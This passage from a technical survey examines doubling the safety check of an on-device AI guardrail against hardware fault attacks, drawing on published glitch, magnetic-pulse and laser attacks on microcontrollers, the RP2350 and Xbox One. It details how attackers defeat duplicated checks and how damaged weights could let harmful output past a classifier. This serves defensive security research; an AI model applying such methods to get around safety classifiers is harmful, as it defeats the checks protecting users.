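Voting suits a machine that has to keep running, such as the traffic light controller that Slooff and colleagues tested. A guardrail rarely needs it, because it can safely block the answer when the copies disagree. Voting is also easier to beat than requiring agreement. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of beating each copy, independently of the others. If two copies must agree, the attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. With a majority vote among three copies, the attacker only needs to beat any two, and the chance rises to about 3 in 10,000. The third copy helps only if all three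 must find the answer harmless, which lowers the chance to one in a million.

### Repeating the branch, the comparison or the classifier

"Doubling the check" can mean three different things for an AI guardrail, depending on how much of the work the device repeats.

A minimal doubled check repeats only the branch. The processor compares 0.9 with 0.5 once and records the result, then two consecutive branches use that record. If a fault removes one branch, the other still sends the processor to the blocking code. But if the recorded result is wrong, both branches go the wrong way.

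Repeating the comparison means reading the score and the limit again, comparing them again and branching again. This catches a one-time error in comparing the values or reading them, but not a wrong score in memory, because both comparisons use that score.

Some compilers can add such comparisons automatically. AdaCore's *Security Hardening Features* documents experimental options in the GCC compiler that follow a comparison with its reverse. For example, after testing whether two values are equal, the program tests whether they are unequal and stops if the results contradict each other. Oliva (2021), who submitted the options, wrote that processors may misbehave when an attacker deprives them of power. Oliva claimed only that the extra tests "reduce the likelihood" of the program going too far down an unexpected path.

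The deepest version runs the whole classifier again. This also catches a transient fault in the classifier's arithmetic, such as one that turns 0.9 into 0.1. It does not help if both runs use the same damaged weights. Parallel hardware sometimes adds numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the score, so the device should compare the two verdicts or allow a small difference between the scores.

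Programmers will probably have to write the second call to the classifier by hand. GlitchResistor, a tool by Spensky and colleagues that adds defences during compilation, repeats a comparison and the instructions that prepare its inputs. It does not repeat calls to other functions, because a second call might have side effects. A classifier normally runs as a function call, so the tool would not repeat it.

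| What the device repeats | What it catches in one round | What can still defeat both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The branch | A skipped or misdirected branch | A wrong comparison result, score or limit |
| The comparison | Also a wrong comparison or a misread value | A wrong score or limit in memory |
| The classifier | Also a transient error in computing the score | Damaged weights, a wrong limit or altered text |

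The second check can be a different test of the same property instead of a copy of the first. *CHERI under Fault Injection*, which concerns processors with built-in memory protection, describes this approach, which adds less overhead than full duplication. Skipping one test does not skip the other, because they are separate instructions in separate places. A guardrail could likewise follow its main classifier with a smaller one of a different design, although the smaller one might miss harmful text that the main one catches.

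Learned refusal doesn't fit this scheme well because it produces no verdict to compare. A device could generate the whole answer twice and compare the texts, but that would double the slowest part of the process and probably wouldn't reveal damaged weights.

### What each depth costs

Repeating a branch or a comparison adds very little running time or code. When Spensky and colleagues doubled every branch in a microcontroller's start-up program, the program took 1,933 clock cycles instead of 1,736 (an increase of 11.35%), and the software grew by 6%. A guardrail has only a few critical branches, so its user would not notice the extra time from doubling them.

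The time added by running a classifier again depends on its design. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a prompt filter that converts the text into a list of numbers and then scores the list with a small classifier. The conversion takes 35.27 milliseconds, and the fastest classifier takes 2.32. Repeating both steps doubles the total time. Repeating only the classifier adds about 6%, but it leaves the conversion as a single point of failure, since a fault there would give both runs the same wrong numbers.

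Guardrails that are themselves language models take much longer. The phone guardrail by Zhang and colleagues takes a median of 4.7 seconds to judge one action on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end phone processor, even with 4-bit weights. Running it twice would take more than nine seconds for every tap the agent wants to make. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a smaller safety classifier that took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token on a Motorola phone. At 2.5 seconds per check, checking a long answer four times as it appeared would take ten seconds, and doubling each check would bring the total to twenty.

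Energy figures are scarcer. *Exstill* (2026) compares its proposed language-model processor with NVIDIA's B300 server chip. The B300 generates 6.2 tokens per joule with a guardrail model of 1.7 billion parameters, and a verdict takes 14 tokens, so each verdict uses about 2.3 joules. That is a very small share of the roughly 60,000 joules in a phone's battery, but a server chip handling twelve users at once is a poor guide to a phone's energy use. On present evidence, delay is a bigger obstacle to running a classifier twice than energy.

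A maker could run the classifier twice only for risky actions, such as payments, and repeat just the comparison for other actions. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* gives an example of how much time selective protection can save. Protecting whole encryption and hashing programs instruction by instruction added 114% to 186% to their running time, while protecting only the last two rounds of one encryption program added 18.6%.

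### The chance of beating both rounds

The value of the second round depends on two probabilities:

```
chance of beating both rounds = p × q
```

Here p is the chance that an attempt beats round 1, and q is the chance that it also beats round 2, given that it beat round 1. If the rounds fail independently, q equals p and the chance of beating both is p². If whatever beats round 1 always beats round 2, q is 1 and the chance of beating both is p, so the second round adds no protection.

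Suppose p is 1% and the attacker makes one attempt a second. A single check then lasts 100 seconds on average, and two independent rounds last 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Both assumptions are realistic for a chip on a laboratory bench. Liu and colleagues list success rates close to 1% for glitches and magnetic pulses, and Moro and colleagues needed about a second per attempt because they restarted their microcontroller each time.

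If each attempt on a language model takes 30 seconds, the averages are 50 minutes and about three and a half days. The longer time is a serious obstacle for someone who has borrowed a robot for an afternoon, but a phone's owner could leave automated equipment running over a long weekend.

There are good reasons to expect q to be small. According to Boone and Khan, disturbing several instructions in quick succession often has different or more severe effects than disturbing one. Liu and colleagues report that researchers generally consider it too complex to find good settings for several glitches together. Spensky and colleagues note that the equipment may not have time to recharge between the two checks.

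But q is unlikely to be as small as p. The rounds usually run identical code, so learning to disturb one teaches an attacker a lot about how to disturb the other. A single fault may also spoil both rounds. Measured values of q lie between the two extremes. Spensky and colleagues found roughly 14% to 38% in clock-glitch tests under conditions that favoured the attacker.

The depth of doubling can raise or lower q depending on the attack, so no single depth is best against every attacker. Two adjacent branches are so close together that a single disturbance can spoil both, although an attacker would find it hard to hit them with separate ones. Two runs of a slow classifier are seconds apart, so a short transient fault in one is unlikely to reach the other, but the attacker's equipment has plenty of time to recharge for a second fault.

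### Locking the device after a few detected faults

A doubled check can also show that someone is attacking the device. If a fault gets past a single check, the device shows the answer and has no sign that anything went wrong. With a doubled check, a fault that gets past round 1 but not round 2 makes the two rounds disagree. The device can count these disagreements and disable the model after a few.

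Each time round 1 fails, the attacker either wins, with probability q, or adds one to the count. If the device locks at the third detected fault, the attacker's overall chance of winning first is:

```
1 - (1 - q)^3
```

The formula no longer contains p, so a lower p only delays the end of the contest. The table again assumes that p is 1% and that the attacker makes one attempt a second.

| Value of q | Chance per attempt | Average wait without a lock | Chance of success before the lock |
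|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent rounds) | 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 3% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 17 minutes | 27% |
| 25% | 1 in 400 | 7 minutes | 58% |
| 100% (fully dependent rounds) | 1 in 100 | 100 seconds | 100% |

A lock makes a good doubled check much stronger but does little for a poor one. If the rounds are independent and there is no lock, an attacker is nearly certain to succeed within a few hours. With a lock, the attacker has about five minutes on average before the device locks, and a 97% chance of failing. Getting one forbidden answer would then take 34 phones on average. With q at 25%, two phones would usually be enough.

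The calculation holds only if the count survives a restart. If the device keeps the count only in working memory, switching the power off erases it. A fault could also corrupt the count, and the code that reads it ends in another branch that a fault could skip.

Makers may hesitate to lock out a paying customer over a few errors that could be accidental. Spensky and colleagues leave the response to the developer, and suggest that a games console might just report the attempt or refuse updates, while a critical military system might destroy its data or itself. For a phone, disabling the model for a day would be a sensible compromise. An attacker could then trigger only a few detected faults a day, and an honest user with a faulty chip would lose one feature for a while.

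### A proof for one skipped instruction

The strongest formal result in favour of redundancy is *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks*, by Nicolas Moro and three colleagues, which examines repeating individual instructions on ARM microcontrollers. Its fault model lets the attacker do only one thing, which is to skip a single instruction. Any change that instruction would have made to memory or registers is lost, but all other values stay correct.

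Some instructions, such as copying a number from one register to another, are easy to protect because running them twice has the same effect as running them once. If a fault removes either copy of the instruction, the other still has that effect. Branches that only jump to another place are also in this group, so the method would duplicate the branch to the blocking code.

An instruction that adds 1 to a register is harder to protect, since running it twice adds 2. The researchers split such instructions into steps that are safe to repeat. The program copies the old value into a spare register, twice, and then computes the new value from that copy, also twice. They worked out replacements for nearly all of the 151 instructions in ARM's Thumb-2 set, but found no general solution for a few, such as those that communicate with other hardware.

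To prove that a replacement works, the researchers modeled the original instruction and its replacement as two small abstract machines. They then used a model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of events, to confirm that both machines end in the same state wherever a single skip occurs. Most of these proofs used 4-bit registers instead of 32-bit ones to keep the number of cases manageable. The researchers report that larger registers gave the same results wherever the checker could handle them.

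The proof covers each replacement separately, so a program survives several skips as long as no two fall within the same replacement. This is an advantage over repeating a whole function, where an attacker can skip the same instruction in each run. In 2014, the researchers did not consider two faults within a few clock cycles a realistic threat. That assumption looks weaker now that Boulifa and colleagues have shown that one glitch can affect up to seven instructions in a row.

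The scheme also tolerates faults without detecting them. If a fault removes one copy of an instruction, the program continues correctly and records no fault. A maker who wanted the device to lock after a certain number of faults would have to add a separate comparison to detect them.

### The laboratory test

Later in 2014, Moro and colleagues tested the scheme on a 32-bit microcontroller. They also tested a scheme by Barenghi and colleagues that runs an instruction twice, keeps both results and calls an error routine if they differ. They fired one magnetic pulse per run and counted wrong results, so the test covered any errors the pulses caused, not only skipped instructions. It did not cover an attacker who fires two pulses in one run.

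The tolerance scheme left very few wrong results when protecting a single function call, but only after the researchers made every instruction 32 bits long. The chip fetches 32 bits of program at a time, and many of its instructions are 16 bits long, so both copies of an instruction could arrive in the same fetch, where one pulse spoiled them both. The detection scheme also needed this change. With short instructions, it left the program with more vulnerable moments than it had without protection.

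Moro and colleagues then protected parts of FreeRTOS, a small operating system for microcontrollers. On the code that starts the system's first task, the tolerance scheme worked well against only one of the two pulse polarities they tried. They attribute this to the fault model, because their pulses sometimes turned one instruction into another, which the proof doesn't cover. The detection scheme did better on a different piece of FreeRTOS code when they applied it to all 14 instructions, leaving fewer than 20 wrong results at each pulse strength. When they protected only the instructions that load data, faults in the others still got through.

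For an AI guardrail, the test supports doubling a short, well-understood check, with an error routine for when the two results disagree. It gives less support for running a whole program through an automatic tool and trusting the result.

### Twice as many faults in a simulation

Neither of these studies measured what happens when an attacker also causes faults in the added checks. Boespflug, Bouguern and colleagues (2023) measured this in *A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections*, using Lazart, a tool that searches a program for every combination of faults that defeats it. The search ran entirely in software. The experiment's fault model allows the attacker up to eight faults, each of which reverses the outcome of one test in the program without corrupting stored data.

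Their example compares a four-digit PIN with the correct one when all four digits are wrong. In the unprotected version, Lazart found five attacks, which needed one, two, three, four and four faults. The researchers then duplicated each test in the code and added a check at the end of the loop. Lazart again found five attacks, but each now needed twice as many faults (two, four, six, eight and eight), so no single-fault attack remained.

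This is the clearest published support for the idea that a second check forces the attacker to cause a second fault. The harm check has the same structure as one of these tests, so under the same fault model an attacker would also have to reverse two tests to get past the doubled version. Withstanding two such faults would require a third check.

In the same paper, the researchers proved that repeating a test protects against one reversed test, but found that it fails against a fault that strikes after the test. Such a fault lets the program take the correct branch and finish the code for that outcome, but then makes it run on into the code for the other. A guardrail with this flaw could correctly run the code that blocks an answer and then run the code that shows it. The researchers found that a different defence did protect against this fault. In that defence, the program records which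 block of code it should enter and verifies this on arrival.

Lazart counts faults but does not estimate how hard they are to cause. Two reversed tests count as two faults even if one voltage dip could reverse both. The study shows that the attacker has to beat round 2 as well as round 1, but it gives no value for q in the formula.

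## How doubled checks have failed

A doubled check can fail because one disturbance spoils both copies, because an attacker causes several separate faults in one run, or because both copies work correctly on the same bad data. The evidence comes from microcontrollers and start-up code, and none of it from guardrails on language models.

### One glitch across several instructions

A pipelined processor starts the next instruction before finishing the current one. The table shows how a doubled comparison moves through a simplified three-stage pipeline.

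| Clock cycle | Fetch | Decode | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparison 1 | | |
| 2 | Branch 1 | Comparison 1 | |
| 3 | Comparison 2 | Branch 1 | Comparison 1 |
| 4 | Branch 2 | Comparison 2 | Branch 1 |

In cycle 4, the processor executes the first branch while it fetches the second, so a one-cycle disturbance can affect both. The errors would probably differ because the branches are at different stages, but that doesn't help the defender much. The attack works as long as neither branch leads to the blocking code.

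Yuce, Ghalaty and colleagues (2016), in *Software Fault Resistance is Futile*, used this overlap to defeat several software protections with single clock glitches. These included running an instruction twice, running it three times, and the scheme that Moro and his colleagues had formally proved. They tested the attacks on LEON3, an open-design 32-bit processor with a seven-stage pipeline, which they built on an FPGA.

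In the duplication scheme, the program loads a value into two registers, compares them and jumps to an error routine if they differ. In a longer paper the next year, Yuce and colleagues report that a single glitch could corrupt one copy and also disable the comparison or the branch after it, so the program carried on with the wrong value instead of jumping to the error routine. They also tried to cause the same error in both copies with one glitch, but could not, because the copies were at different stages and came out with different errors.

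Neither the two-round harm check nor the proven scheme ends in a single comparison, so the attack on that scheme is more relevant to the harm check. The scheme fails only if both copies of an instruction fail, but one glitch turned both copies into other instructions and left a meaningless value in the register.

The proof is still valid, because it covers only one skipped instruction and the glitch changed two. Moro and colleagues had already seen one pulse corrupt two short instructions that their chip fetched together, and they fixed this by making the instructions longer. On LEON3, the two copies were in different pipeline stages when the glitch hit, so longer instructions would not have stopped it from changing both.

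Schaumont (2016), one of the researchers, explains in a blog post that designers interleaved the two copies, instruction by instruction, to make identical faults harder to cause. Interleaving did make them harder to cause, but it also placed the copies close enough together for one glitch to affect both.

The researchers also defeated a parity check, which records whether a value contains an odd or even number of 1s and so misses any error that changes an even number of bits. In a further test, they attacked an encryption program that used both parity checks and duplication. One glitch could get past both protections, and the researchers recovered eight bits of the program's key from five faulty outputs.

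These experiments show what a single glitch can do, but the researchers did not report how often the glitches succeeded. They also knew the processor's design in detail and supplied its clock from outside, which someone holding a phone normally cannot do. Yuce and colleagues point out that voltage glitches can cause the same kind of timing error.

For a guardrail, this means that repeating the branch, the form of doubling that takes the least computation, is also the most exposed. Two adjacent branches can be in the pipeline at the same time, while running the classifier a second time would put millions of instructions between them.

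Cojocar, Papagiannopoulos and Timmers (2017), in *Instruction Duplication*, also tested duplicated instructions under fault attack and concluded that duplication does not give strong protection in practice. They found that duplication also increases side-channel leakage, which is information that a chip reveals through physical effects such as its power use. An attacker would gain little from reading a harm score this way, but much more from reading a key that decrypts a model's secret weights. Duplicating the code that handles such a key may make faults harder to use but also make the key easier to read.

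### Four faults in one run

Until recently, engineers had good reason to treat multi-fault attackers as unrealistic. To cause several faults in one run, an attacker has to find settings for all of them together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of faults. Suitable lasers existed, but even a single-laser setup costs around $100,000.

In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) removed much of that obstacle for voltage glitches. They built low-cost equipment that could cause several glitches in one run and developed a faster way to search for glitch settings. They tested this approach on microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, an ARM technology that isolates a secure part of the chip, which holds secrets, from less trusted code.

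Two of the chips, both from NXP, have a doubled check in hardware. For certain security settings, the program writes the same value to a register and to a duplicate register. If a fault stops one of the writes, the registers no longer match and the chip detects the attack.

To read secrets from the less trusted side, the researchers had to defeat four things in a single run: a memory protection, a second protection that cross-checks it, that second protection's duplicate register, and the handover from secure to less trusted code. They made a million attempts, repeated the experiment and averaged the results. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the chance of defeating each item after defeating the ones before it.

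| Defeated in the same run | Success rate | Chance, given the earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory protection | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Also the second protection | 2.51% | 5.6% |
| Also its duplicate register | 0.23% | 9.2% |
| Also the handover | About 0.0003% | About 0.13% |

The paper gives two values for the last success rate. The text gives 0.0003%, or three in a million, but the table gives 0.0000003, or three in ten million. The text is almost certainly right, because a million attempts took a day and a half and the researchers report one success every half day, which makes three per million. At the lower rate, the two million attempts would have produced 0.6 successes on average. Even the higher rate is based on only about six successes, so the true rate could be anywhere from one to six or seven in a million.

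If all four faults had been independent and as easy to inject as the first, the success rates would have been 20% for two faults, 9% for three and 4% for four. The real rates were far lower. Saß and colleagues don't give separate rates for the later targets, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from harder targets and how much from interference between glitches. They mention that each glitch can affect the next one unpredictably.

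The second protection and its duplicate allow a fairer test because they are the only doubled check among the four. Once the memory protection had failed, the attempt defeated the second protection 5.6% of the time. An equally hard and independent duplicate would also have failed 5.6% of the time, for an overall failure rate of 0.14%. The actual duplicate failed 9.2% of the time, for an overall rate of 0.23%. It therefore gave somewhat less protection than an equally hard and independent duplicate would have, though it may just have been easier to defeat.

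The duplicate made the attack about 11 times harder. At the researchers' rate of nearly eight attempts a second, the duplicate alone would have raised the average wait from about five seconds to just under a minute. The handover made the attack hundreds of times harder still and accounts for nearly all of the half-day wait, so the final figure overstates the strength of a duplicated check.

Duplication did even worse in a separate experiment. The researchers wrote a small program that imitated only the register and its duplicate, found good settings for two glitches, and made 100,000 attempts. Both writes failed in 21.2% of them. In the formula for beating both rounds, q must therefore be at least 21.2%, since p cannot exceed 100%. If the two faults were independent and equally likely, each would have worked 46% of the time. Even fully independent copies protect poorly against an attacker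 who can cause single faults that reliably.

The search for settings took 11 to 28 minutes for the small program, compared with 8 to 21 hours for a conventional search. For all four targets on the real chip, it took about 3½ to 14 hours. An attacker could therefore find settings and get a first success in about a day.

Saß and colleagues also tested an attack that required two neighbouring instructions to fail, and they reported the kind of success rate that the LEON3 experiments lack. The instructions were not copies of each other. A single glitch made both fail in 24% of attempts, compared with only 15% for two separate glitches. An attacker may therefore need only one fault to defeat two copies placed next to each other.

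Attacks on the other NXP chip succeeded about as often as on the first. The researchers attacked two chips from other makers with three faults each, and succeeded about once in 290 attempts on one and once in 3,900 on the other. These chips lack the duplicate register, but they also differ from the NXP chips in other ways, so the difference in success rates does not measure how much protection duplication adds.

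These were fast microcontrollers running the manufacturer's own example program. If each attempt on a language model took 30 seconds, a 0.23% success rate would mean an average wait of about 3.6 hours, and a rate of three in a million would mean nearly four months. A phone's owner might wait hours but probably not months. NXP acknowledged the findings, and the researchers were working with it on a fix when they published.

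### A random wait before each copy

The attack depended on the two writes happening at the same moments in every run. Saß and colleagues propose adding a short, random wait before each write, so that settings that worked in one run fail in the next. The programmer would mark the critical steps, and the compiler would add the waits only there, so the program would barely slow down.

They estimate that random waits of zero to nine clock cycles before each of two targets would make the attack 100 times less likely to succeed, because an attacker would have to guess both waits, each with ten possible lengths. The estimate assumes that an attempt fails if its timing is off by a single cycle. Their experiments support this assumption, since a timing difference of less than one cycle was enough to prevent any success. They did not report testing the random waits.

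The factor of 100 also requires a separate wait before each copy. If the program waited once and then ran both copies, the gap between them would stay the same. The attacker would have to guess only one length, so the reduction would be tenfold.

A hundredfold reduction matters more when the attack is already difficult. It would cut the small program's 21.2% success rate to 0.21%, but at eight attempts a second, an attacker would still need only about a minute on average to succeed. If the same reasoning held for all four targets on the NXP chip, four random waits would make the attack 10,000 times harder, and the average time to succeed would grow from half a day to almost 14 years.

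### Five attacks on the RP2350

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller with secure boot and several protections against faults. It offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from a locked chip's one-time-programmable memory, which holds keys and security settings. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

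According to IOActive (2025), a security company that took part, two independent firms had tested the chip's secure boot process and glitch detectors for months before the launch. Each of the four detectors works like a small doubled check. It contains two storage cells that should always match, and it resets the chip if they differ. The designers also planned for a glitch that changes both cells at once. One cell's signal takes longer to return to its input, so the cells should differ one clock cycle later.

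A "redundancy coprocessor" protects the start-up code. Its functions include validating numbers and yes-or-no values, confirming that the program's steps run in the right order, and inserting random delays (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025, *Security through Transparency*). If it finds a problem, it halts the chip.

Five attacks broke the chip's security, and all of them needed physical access. Four came from contestants, as Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reported in January 2025. The fifth came from Hextree, a team the company had hired to evaluate the chip.

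| Found by | Disturbance | How the attack worked | Did it beat a duplicated calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hextree | Two magnetic faults | A wrong lock setting passed a comparison of two results | Yes |
| Aedan Cullen | Loss of power to the settings memory | The memory returned a known test value in place of the real settings | No, but it beat a consistency check |
| Marius Muench | One voltage glitch | A request changed after the hardened code had checked it | No |
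| Kévin Courdesses | One laser fault | The signature check examined the wrong data | No |
| IOActive | None | A microscope technique read the memory cells | No |

Hextree's attack is the closest test of whether a doubled check stops an attacker who can cause two faults. Before the chip lets a user connect over USB, it locks the pages of memory that hold secrets. The program calculates each lock setting twice, halts if the results differ, and then reads the stored setting back. Hextree used two well-timed magnetic faults to get past these checks and leave a page unlocked. Raspberry Pi described the double fault as achievable "with reasonable reliability" but gave no success rate, so this attack doesn't provide a value for q.

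Saß and colleagues wrote in 2023 that engineers did not usually consider magnetic pulses for multi-fault attacks, because the equipment takes too long to recharge between pulses. Hommes and colleagues met that limit when they tried to test their own doubled calculation. Hextree's result with magnetic pulses shows that a defender can't rely on this recharge time.

Hextree also found that side-channel measurements of the chip can reveal the coprocessor's random delays. This weakens Saß and colleagues' proposed remedy, since their factor of 100 depends on the attacker having to guess the delays. If an attacker can observe a delay as it happens, the benefit may be much smaller. Neither Hextree's published results nor Raspberry Pi's account includes an estimate of the reduction.

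Muench and Courdesses each needed only one fault because they avoided the doubled code. In Muench's attack, hardened code correctly checked a request to restart the chip, but the code that carried out the request did not verify what it received. A guardrail would have the same flaw if a doubled check produced a correct verdict and unprotected code then acted on it. Muench's work took months and included many dead ends.

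IOActive separately tested the glitch detectors by applying voltage glitches while a simple test program ran. It counted an attempt as successful if it disturbed the program without setting off a detector. At the lowest of the four sensitivity levels, up to 14% of attempts succeeded, and at the third, nearly 7% did. At the highest, about one in 625,000 succeeded, but at 30 attempts a second, a success would still take less than six hours on average.

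That is a nearly 90,000-fold reduction, compared with 11-fold from NXP's duplicate register. The two figures come from different chips and programs, but the large gap suggests that a good detector can add far more protection than a second copy. But a detector helps only against disturbances that reach it. Laser light and magnetic pulses act on a small area and can miss all four detectors, as the attacks by Courdesses and Hextree showed.

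IOActive expected that adding redundancy or random delays in software could extend a voltage attack on a real product to several months. That estimate is reasonable for the technique IOActive tested, since the laboratory conditions were ideal and the test program gave the attacker a new opportunity every few clock cycles, but it doesn't cover the magnetic pulses Hextree used.

Raspberry Pi paid all four contestants the full prize. It also lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detection worked, how hard it is to cause several faults reliably when the timing is uncertain, and how much a laser attack costs. By lowering the second estimate, the company admitted that it had relied too much on attackers failing to cause two faults.

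Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes a revised chip that the company released in July 2025. A new boot ROM blocks the attacks by Hextree, Muench and Courdesses and adds further defences. Changes to the circuits around the settings memory block Cullen's attack. The microscope attack still works, and Raspberry Pi promised advice on storing secrets in a form that resists it. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew its remaining stock.

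Owners of original chips can block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by turning off certain features. Blocking Hextree's attack means giving up software updates over USB. When Raspberry Pi announced the results, it had no fix for Cullen's or Courdesses's attack on existing chips.

### Two glitches on the Xbox One

The Xbox One's boot ROM went unbroken for about 12 years. In 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack that used two voltage glitches in the same start-up. Schneier (2026) reported the attack that March in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* and noted Gaasedelen's view that no patch can fix the weakness because it is in the silicon.

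One of the two glitches stopped the console from setting up its memory protection, and the other diverted the processor to data the attacker had supplied. Neither had to defeat a second copy of the same check. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* (2026), the console verifies two signatures, but the attacker gained control before it checked them. Repeating the signature checks would not have stopped the attack, just as the repeated reads in the ESP32 V3 did not stop a fault that diverted its processor.

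Semiconductor Engineering reports a success rate of about 1% for each glitch in the Xbox attack and one in 10,000 for both. Independent faults would give the same combined rate, but the article may have multiplied the two rates instead of reporting a separate measurement. If the faults were independent, the likely reason is that they struck different operations at different times. Two copies of the same check give an attacker more opportunity to reuse what worked on the first, so the Xbox figure probably overstates the protection a doubled check provides.

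The console also randomised its timing, but the attack still worked after millions of restarts to find reliable settings. An attacker would hardly spend that effort to get one forbidden answer from a phone. It could be worthwhile where one success has lasting value. Here, success let the attacker decrypt the console's software. Secret model weights on a locked device would offer a similar reward.

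The Xbox attack is therefore good evidence that people can cause two coordinated faults in a commercial product with strong protections, but not that a duplicated check can fail. The evidence for that comes from Hextree's attack and the part of the NXP attack that defeated the second protection and its duplicate. The other two faults in the NXP attack, like those on the Xbox, served separate purposes.

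### When both copies agree on the wrong answer

Cullen's attack on the RP2350 worked differently, and it is the nearest tested example of a problem that could affect AI guardrails. When the chip starts, it reads its security settings from memory. Just before or after each important read, it also reads a "guard" value it already knows. If a power fault corrupts the memory's output, the guard value should come out wrong and reveal the fault.

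The chip checked its memory by reading a guard value. But when the memory lost power at the wrong moment, it kept returning the last value read from it, which was the guard value. The check therefore passed, and the chip accepted the guard value in place of its real settings. The check missed the fault because it relied on the same memory as the data it was meant to protect.

Damaged weights could defeat a doubled classifier for a similar reason, because both rounds would calculate with the same wrong numbers:

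```
round 1: score = f(damaged weights, answer) = 0.1
round 2: score = f(damaged weights, answer) = 0.1
```

With intact weights, the harmful answer would have scored 0.9. With the corrupted weights, it passes both rounds of the check. Adding a third round and taking a majority vote would not help, because the third round would give the same result.

Repeating a calculation reveals errors that differ between the runs, so it should miss an error in data that both runs share, such as a damaged weight. This is an inference from a general principle. No published experiment appears to have damaged a safety classifier's weights on a physical chip and then run the classifier twice, but experiments do support separate parts of the argument. On the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, damage from one pulse lasted until the researchers reloaded the model. In Horvath and colleagues' tests, persistent faults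 weakened refusal across many requests.

Nobody has measured how often such damage would help an attacker. The classifier would have to give harmful text a low score while still working well enough for the device to run. Random damage could just as easily make it block everything. So p, the chance of beating round 1, may be small for this kind of fault, but q would be close to 1.

A successful persistent fault can also help an attacker more than a successful transient one. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance per attempt of causing a useful fault. Against two independent rounds, the attacker would need an average of 10,000 attempts with transient faults for each forbidden answer. Causing useful damage to the weights would take an average of 100 attempts, and that damage might then let through many forbidden answers until the device reloaded the model.

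For a doubled check, a fault counts as persistent if its error lasts from one round to the next, and that depends partly on the program. Dumont and colleagues caused errors as a chip read its weights from flash memory, while the stored weights stayed correct. If a device rereads the weights for each round, such an error affects only one round, and the other can catch it. If the device copies the weights into working memory once and uses that copy for both rounds, the same brief error spoils both.

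The same reasoning applies to everything else the rounds share. Both may call the same copy of the classifier's code, and Shanmugam and colleagues saw a single pulse lead to a lasting damaged instruction in memory. Both rounds also score whatever text the program gives them. In Courdesses's attack, the RP2350 verified one piece of software and then ran another. A guardrail with a similar fault could correctly score a harmless text twice and then show a harmful one.

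Two runs on damaged weights would sometimes disagree, but a maker can't rely on this to catch the damage. If the score fell very close to the limit, small differences in the order of the additions could put the two results on opposite sides of it. Some damage might also make the device unstable, so that its results varied from run to run.

Locking the device after a few disagreements would not solve the problem, because the device counts no disagreement when both rounds reach the same wrong verdict.

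## Measures that strengthen a doubled check

In *Shuffled-ArgMax*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) protected a classifier's final decision step with a repeated check and two other measures, then attacked it with two voltage faults in one run. This is the closest published test of a strengthened doubled check on a neural network, although the network runs on a microcontroller and recognises handwritten digits, a task unrelated to safety.

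### A protected decision on one microcontroller

The researchers attacked ArgMax, the step that goes through the ten scores one by one, keeps the highest so far and returns the digit it belongs to. An ordinary program takes the digits in the same order every time, and the chip's power use reveals details of the decision that helped the researchers time their faults. They could change the answer to any of the nine wrong digits, and 56.92% of attempts on the ordinary program produced the digit they wanted, compared with none on the protected version.

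The protected version processes the digits in random order, so a fault at a fixed moment affects a different digit in each run. It also checks that the loop ran correctly, which should catch faults like those that ended the softmax loop early in the experiments by Fukuda, Lee and their colleagues. Finally, it verifies the winning digit again before reporting it. Wu and colleagues describe the extra running time as small compared with the whole network's, which is plausible because ten comparisons are a tiny part of the network's computation.

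A random order would protect a guardrail less than it would a digit classifier. If an attack has to be timed to one particular digit, shuffling ten digits gives it a 1 in 10 chance, which would cut its success rate from 56.92% to about 5.7%. A safety classifier with two classes has only two possible orders, so shuffling would cut the rate to about 28%. The loop check and the repeated verification would have to stop the remaining attacks.

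The 0% figure also counts only attempts to produce a chosen digit, whereas a two-class guardrail fails on any wrong answer about a harmful text. And 1,000 failures in a row can't rule out a true success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an owner making one attempt a second would succeed in less than six minutes on average.

The larger gap is that Wu and colleagues kept the attack the same after adding the protection. Their test shows that an attack tuned to the old program fails on the new one, but a device's owner could study the new program too and adapt the attack. The team's earlier poster, *Cracking the AI Nut*, used a standard shuffling method to hide the power pattern and left fault tests for later. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), the usual software version of that method can reveal the shuffled order through side channels, and the paper proposes a version that resists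 this. The known weakness lets someone sort recorded measurements afterwards, which is easier than learning the order while the program runs. In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead mask the ArgMax step, splitting its values into random parts so that power use reveals less about them.

Other hardware may also respond differently. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) attacked the same final step on an FPGA and used a single clock glitch to change a network's answer to a chosen class. The weakness is therefore not limited to Wu and colleagues' chip, but their remedy has been shown to work only on that chip.

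### A check whose result later steps need

A guardrail that compares one score with one limit has almost nothing to shuffle, so it needs different protection. In the three-line harm check, the comparison produces a single bit, and one error in that bit can release the answer. A programmer can instead make the comparison produce a number that the rest of the program needs in order to work.

Boone and Khan recommend representing "show" by one unlikely number with a mixture of 1s and 0s, and treating every other number as "block". The program can also store an inverted copy beside the verdict and block the answer if the two don't correspond. If a fault sets the verdict to zero or scrambles it, the program then blocks the answer. Boone and Khan also repeat each condition three times, so that an attacker who makes the processor skip or misjudge any two instructions should still fail. They call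 this "double glitch resistance". Their fault model assumes that a glitch cannot change values already in the processor's registers, but Shanmugam and colleagues saw a magnetic pulse change them.

*Securing Conditional Branches in the Presence of Fault Attacks* (2018) protects the numbers a branch depends on as well as the branch itself. It notes that duplicated branches usually share the hardware that selects the address of the next instruction, which remains a single point of failure. Its remedy uses an AN code, which stores each number multiplied by a constant, A, so any value that isn't a multiple of A must be wrong.

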